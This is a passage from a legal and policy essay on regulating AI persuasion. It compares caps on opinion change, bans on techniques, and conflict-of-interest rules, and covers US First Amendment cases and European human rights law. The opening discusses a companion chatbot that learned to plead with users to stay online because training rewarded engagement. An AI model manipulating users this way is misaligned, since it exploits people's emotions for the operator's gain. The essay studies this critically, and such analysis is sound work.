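- The system had alternatives. It did, since it could have said goodbye.
- It can observe the result. It can, if the user sends another message.
- It foresees that pleading will make the user stay. This is hard to establish, because a language model's expectations aren't written down anywhere that an inspector can easily read.
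- The result benefits the system. It does if training rewarded longer conversations, which the operator's records might show.

A model's written reasoning might reveal what the model foresaw, much as the recordings did in DiPlacido's case. But that reasoning may not be what produced the reply, so the lack of any mention of an effect would be little proof that the model didn't foresee it.

Carroll and colleagues also describe changing the consequences of a behaviour to see whether the system adapts. Developers could retrain the companion with simulated users who leave faster when it pleads. If it stops pleading, it probably pleaded because that kept people online. If it continues, it may only be imitating the romantic fiction in its training data. The test is expensive, and an operator that rents its model from another company may be unable to run it. The result also shouldn't decide whether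 the conduct is lawful, because the user receives the same message in both cases.

A legislature could avoid this inquiry by basing liability on the company's state of mind. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who holds that a human manipulator need only intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. Rule 180.1 also covers recklessness. By analogy, a companion operator would be liable if it trained a model to keep users online and ignored the obvious risk that the model would learn to manipulate them. The regulator would need the training objective and the operator's test results, but wouldn't have to settle what the model itself intended. The EU's "objective or effect" wording requires no intent from anyone, but it does require proof that significant harm occurred or was likely.

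### Neutralising the conflict of interest

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that didn't depend on anyone's intent. *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics by Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers* would have applied when a firm used technology to predict or guide investors' behaviour. The firm would have had to check whether the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors' and, if it did, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Telling investors about the conflict would not have been enough.

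Suppose a brokerage earns money from every trade, and its app uses a model to time notifications. If the model is trained on past trades, it may end up sending alarming messages because they make people trade more. Under the proposal, the SEC wouldn't have had to prove that anyone designed the messages to frighten people, or that a particular customer lost money. The firm could have complied by removing trading volume from the model's objective, or by showing that the notifications no longer favoured the firm over its customers.

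The proposal combined parts of both approaches. Eliminating a conflict restricts the means, because it changes what the system optimises, while neutralising its effect restricts the outcome and leaves the method to the firm. The experiment with sponsored books suggested that removing a commercial goal can make a large difference. It is less clear how a firm that kept a conflict would show that it had neutralised the effect, because it would need to know what the model would have recommended without the conflict. This is the missing-price problem again, although a firm can at least run the model with and without the conflict and compare the results.

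Critics objected that the proposal defined the technology broadly enough to cover a spreadsheet. Two of the five commissioners voted against it, and in June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew it along with 13 others. No firm ever had to comply, so there is no evidence on whether a conflict of interest would have been easier to prove than an intention to manipulate. US brokers still have to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a security, but a notification that prompts someone to open the app may not count as a recommendation.

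## How much legitimate persuasion each model would restrict

A law that stops good advice does harm, even if it is easy to enforce. A cap on opinion change treats a sound argument and a trick the same, because it measures only how much people's opinions change. A ban on specific techniques can prohibit tricks while allowing sound arguments, but it may also prohibit the warmth, emotion and tailoring that make advice helpful.

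### Four chatbots

Suppose four chatbots talk to adults.

- A health coach helps someone who wants to exercise more. It remembers their bad knee from last week and tells them how proud they'll feel after a month.
- A debunking chatbot talks to people who believe that NASA faked the moon landings, and answers each of their points with evidence.
- A canvassing bot openly works for a campaign. It argues for a new tax to pay for buses and makes only accurate claims.
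- A rival version of the canvassing bot argues for the same tax but invents some of its figures.

The table applies three laws to them. The ban on techniques covers emotional appeals and the use of health details from earlier sessions, both of which New York prohibits for minors. The effects are invented shifts on a 0–100 scale, relative to a control group.

| Chatbot | Effect | Five-point cap | Ban on techniques | Ban on false claims |
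|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health coach | 12 | Prohibits | Prohibits | Allows |
| Debunking chatbot | 15 | Prohibits | Allows | Allows |
| Accurate canvassing bot | 9 | Prohibits | Allows | Allows |
| Inaccurate canvassing bot | 9 | Prohibits | Allows | Prohibits |

Raising the cap to ten points would make the problem worse, because it would allow the bot that invents figures but still prohibit the coach and the debunker. If the two canvassing bots are equally persuasive, no cap could allow one and prohibit the other. They might well be, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive.

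Measuring the effect against a balanced summary of the evidence would help a little, but a debunker that explained the evidence much more clearly than the summary could still exceed the cap.

Some supporters of a cap would gladly restrict the accurate canvassing bot. A campaign volunteer might talk to 20 voters in an evening, while one company's bot could talk to millions, and one company having that much influence is a reasonable worry even if every claim is true. The worry is much weaker for the coach because its users asked for its influence.

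The ban on techniques prohibits the coach, which is probably the most useful of the four, and allows the bot that invents figures. Careful wording could exempt some coaches. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of New York's act covered flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety. That wording would probably have let a coach praise a teenager for finishing a first run, but the enacted text drops the condition.

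Safeguards can also make a chatbot less useful without anyone noticing. Akbulut and colleagues suspected that safeguards on health topics had made their model less engaging. A less engaging health coach is harmless, but it may fail to persuade people to exercise.

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. With persuasion, the harm from acting too early is easy to overlook, because people who would have exercised more with a warmer AI coach don't know it and so don't complain.

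### Counting only false or harmful changes

A legislature could protect the debunker by counting only movement towards false beliefs. An auditor would ask people factual questions instead of whether they support the bus tax. Suppose the control group answers 11 of 20 questions correctly, people who talked to the accurate bot answer 14, and people who talked to the inaccurate one answer 8. A law against lowering the score would allow the accurate bot and prohibit the inaccurate one, however many votes either changed. This would be a comprehension standard like the one Willis proposed for consumer products.

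The accurate bot could still mislead its users about the cost of the tax by mentioning only the benefits, so the test has to include facts that opponents consider important. A government department shouldn't choose those facts, because ministers could pick questions that embarrass the opposition. A panel with members from rival parties might agree on questions that official statistics can answer, such as what the tax would cost an average household. It would have to leave out questions like whether better buses are worth the money. The law would then leave most political persuasion unrestricted, which is probably right.

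Harm is harder to define than falsehood. For the health coach, the cap could exclude changes towards a goal the user chose. But someone with an eating disorder might ask for help to eat less, and the law would need an exception for that. An outcome limit was meant to avoid judging what a chatbot says, but each of these changes to the rule would require some of that judgement.

### Content and design in American law

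In the United States, judging the content of speech also creates a constitutional problem. Under the First Amendment, courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that depend on what the speech communicates. The state must have a compelling reason for such a law and use the least restrictive means available, and few laws survive this test. A law that restricts speech regardless of its content faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. A law about product design may not raise a free-speech question if the design expresses nothing.

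California's 2024 law on addictive feeds, SB 976, has tested these distinctions. It bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour or showing them like counts, and requires minors' accounts to be private, unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of the law in place while the case continued.

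*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025) found that the restriction on like counts depended on content, because a platform could show a minor a post but not its like count. The restriction failed strict scrutiny, since California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The private-account rule passed intermediate scrutiny because it applies regardless of what a post says.

The court didn't decide whether personalised feeds are speech, because NetChoice hadn't shown how each one worked. But Judge Nelson wrote that an algorithm probably isn't expressive if it responds only to how users behave, and is more likely to be expressive the more it follows people's editorial directions.

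Meta, TikTok and YouTube later asked a trial judge to block the feed rules, and the judge refused in August 2026. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of what users seem to like. He reasoned that a platform promotes cat videos because it predicts that people will watch them, not because its managers think cats are good. The dispute continues, and *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) sets out the argument of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that teenagers have a right to receive recommended posts from other users.

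For chatbots, this reasoning would make deliberate persuasion harder to regulate than accidental persuasion, although most people would blame the deliberate persuader more. A companion chatbot that learned to plead because pleading keeps people online resembles a feed that only reflects its users' behavior, so a state might be able to regulate the pleading as a design feature. A chatbot that argues for a basic income because its operator told it to is following editorial directions, so its output looks more like protected speech. The comparison with feeds is imperfect, though, because a feed selects other people's posts while a chatbot composes its own sentences.

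New York's items on flattery, emotional appeals and personal opinions depend on what the chatbot communicates, so a court could well treat them like the restriction on like counts. The twelve-hour limit on stored details looks more like a design rule. But in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions in their marketing. A court may therefore strike down even a limit on data if its purpose is to make speech less effective. The Court also wrote that a state can't quiet speech because it finds the speech too persuasive, which is a direct objection to a cap on opinion change.

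### Vague harms and specific techniques

Laws that refer to harm without quantifying it have failed for another reason, their vagueness. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act forbids businesses to use children's data in ways they know, or have reason to know, are "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. In March 2026 the same appeals court kept that provision and the act's restriction on dark patterns on hold. Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, found that the provisions didn't clearly identify the conduct they prohibited. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, lists "best interests" and "well-being" among the vague terms.

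The court had earlier rejected a similar complaint about the term "addictive feed", which SB 976 defines by the information the feed uses. The complaint therefore failed against a defined technique but succeeded against an undefined harm. California may be able to fix this easily, though. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity*, by the privacy group EPIC, points out that the court objected only to the wording, which the state could amend. A numerical cap wouldn't be vague either, but it would still restrict speech for being persuasive.

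Management-based regulation can also be challenged in court. In 2024 the same three judges blocked the design code's requirement that businesses assess and mitigate the risk of exposing children to harmful material online. California's chatbot law also requires risk assessments, so an operator could cite that ruling against it. The state would reply that these assessments cover the operator's own product, not other people's posts.

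Drafters also have a reason not to be too specific. *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a Harvard Law Review comment on the case of the same name, criticises how the court treated attempts to block parts of SB 976 for everyone. To get this, a challenger must show that a provision's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its lawful ones. The court accepted this quickly for like counts, which are easy to picture, but demanded a detailed record for feeds. The comment argues that California might have saved the like-count provision by writing "feedback" instead of mentioning likes. New York's undefined term "flattery" could help its law in the same way, unless a court finds it too vague.

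### Selling, campaigning and lying

Courts protect advertising less than other speech. Under the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a state can ban commercial speech that is misleading or promotes something illegal. To restrict other commercial speech, it needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.

A ban on false urgency in sales would easily pass legal review, because a chatbot that invents a deadline is misleading the customer. When a sales technique is truthful, a weak link between the technique and its effect is a legal problem for a ban as well as a practical one. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, more people chose sponsored books from the labelled chatbot than from the one that hid its intent. A state would therefore struggle to defend a ban on covert promotion as a way to reduce sales. It would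 do better to argue that buyers should be able to recognise promotion, since the labels clearly helped them do so.

The companion's plea doesn't fit the commercial test well, because it doesn't propose a sale, though it may earn the operator money. The canvassing bots fall outside the test. Political speech gets the strongest protection, which covers many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about receiving military medals. The ban on false claims dealt best with the four chatbots, but a version that covered campaign claims in general would probably be unconstitutional. A narrower ban, such as one on giving voters the wrong election date, would be more likely to be upheld.

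### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

All of this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech, which is unsettled. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after using a companion chatbot. The company compared its chatbots to characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). In May 2025 the trial judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", quoted in midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*.

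The mother's lawyers argued that speech requires a human who means to communicate something, and cited an old case about a talking cat called Blackie. The company called that precedent misplaced (National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* gives both sides). The human-intent argument is fairly convincing for a chatbot's plea that no employee wrote, but less so for a canvassing bot delivering a message that a campaign chose.

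The ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. According to an account published by MTSU, a university in Tennessee, Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", and she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. That right could matter more than the company's own, because someone who wants to hear the debunker or the canvassing bot has an interest in doing so even if the software has no rights.

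*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts that analysis with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested AI output could be expressive. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle the Garcia case, so an appeal is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

Nobody seems to have challenged New York's chatbot act in court yet. In November 2026 NetChoice sued over a different New York law, the SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The closest AI case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces sexualised images of people. Elon Musk's xAI failed to get the ban blocked in September (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). That ruling is a poor guide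 to how a court would treat flattery because, as Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) complains, the judge held xAI's delay of almost three months against it. The suit that eight states brought against OpenAI in October may produce an answer sooner. It relies on general consumer-protection law (Levy), and OpenAI could raise a free-speech defence.

### Europe and the freedom of thought

European judges are more willing to weigh speech against other interests. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict expression if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. Protecting other people's rights is a legitimate aim, so a court can weigh a listener's autonomy against a speaker's freedom. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation requires significant harm, which should make the ban easier to defend as proportionate.

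In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. The ban covered accurate advertisements as well as false ones. By the same reasoning, a European state might be able to prohibit both canvassing bots, although such a ban would be almost impossible in the United States. However, the vote was nine to eight, and the court took into account that campaigners could still use other media. A ban on all political persuasion by AI would leave them fewer alternatives.

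The Convention also protects freedom of thought, and more strongly than freedom of expression. A state may limit how people act on a belief, but it may not interfere with the belief itself. Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, argues that lawmakers have neglected this right and should apply it to AI. People think aloud to chatbots, so a chatbot can influence their ideas before they are fully formed. Cheong cites an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about the effects of social media, some of them with a biased AI writing assistant. The assistant's suggestions changed its users' attitudes as well as their text.

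Cheong defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition would cover a hidden instruction to promote a basic income, but not a canvassing bot that is open about its purpose and methods. The health coach is harder to classify, because a user who doesn't realise how it uses the detail about their knee arguably lacks full awareness, and the definition doesn't require harm. Cheong considers eliminating manipulation unrealistic and proposes review boards and professional ethics rules for developers, which are closer to management-based regulation than to a ban.

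Freedom of thought is a better argument for banning hidden influence than for capping opinion change. A government that limits how much a chatbot may change people's minds is also interfering with their thinking, especially if they asked to hear the argument. In the United States, the right to freedom of thought would mainly be a reason to pass a law, because the Constitution restrains governments and not private companies.

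### Which laws courts would uphold

American courts are more likely to uphold a mechanism ban than a cap on persuasion, but only if the ban regulates design or deceptive selling. The table gives rough predictions.

| Type of law | Likely result in US courts | How firm the prediction is |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on false claims in sales | Survives | Firm |
| Limit on engagement-driven design for minors | Probably survives | Moderate |
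| Ban on flattery or emotional appeals to minors | Could go either way | Weak |
| The same ban for adults | Probably fails | Moderate |
| Cap on political opinion change | Fails | Firm |

The prediction about political caps is firm because voters could claim a right to hear the arguments even if a chatbot's output isn't the company's speech. A cap on the share of buyers a sales chatbot misleads would have a much better chance of being upheld, since misleading commercial speech has no protection. The difference between the two models therefore matters less in shopping than in politics.

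Court rulings on exposure limits are harder to predict. The California judge declined to block a default limit of one hour a day on minors' personalised feeds. In February 2026 a federal judge had blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day on social media for under-16s (Kalau 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). The rulings may differ because Virginia's limit applied to social media use in general, but two rulings by different judges are limited evidence.

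The predictions about design rest mostly on one appeals court, on preliminary rulings and on cases about social media. Courts elsewhere disagree about how far states can go to protect children. In June 2026 another appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media, a ruling that Masnick and Gellis criticised in Techdirt. The same month, a judge in Nebraska blocked that state's age checks and parental-consent rules but left the dashboard for parents in place (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026)). New York's chatbot act also relies on age checks, and the strongest challenge to it might come from an adult who has to prove their age before a chatbot may offer an opinion.
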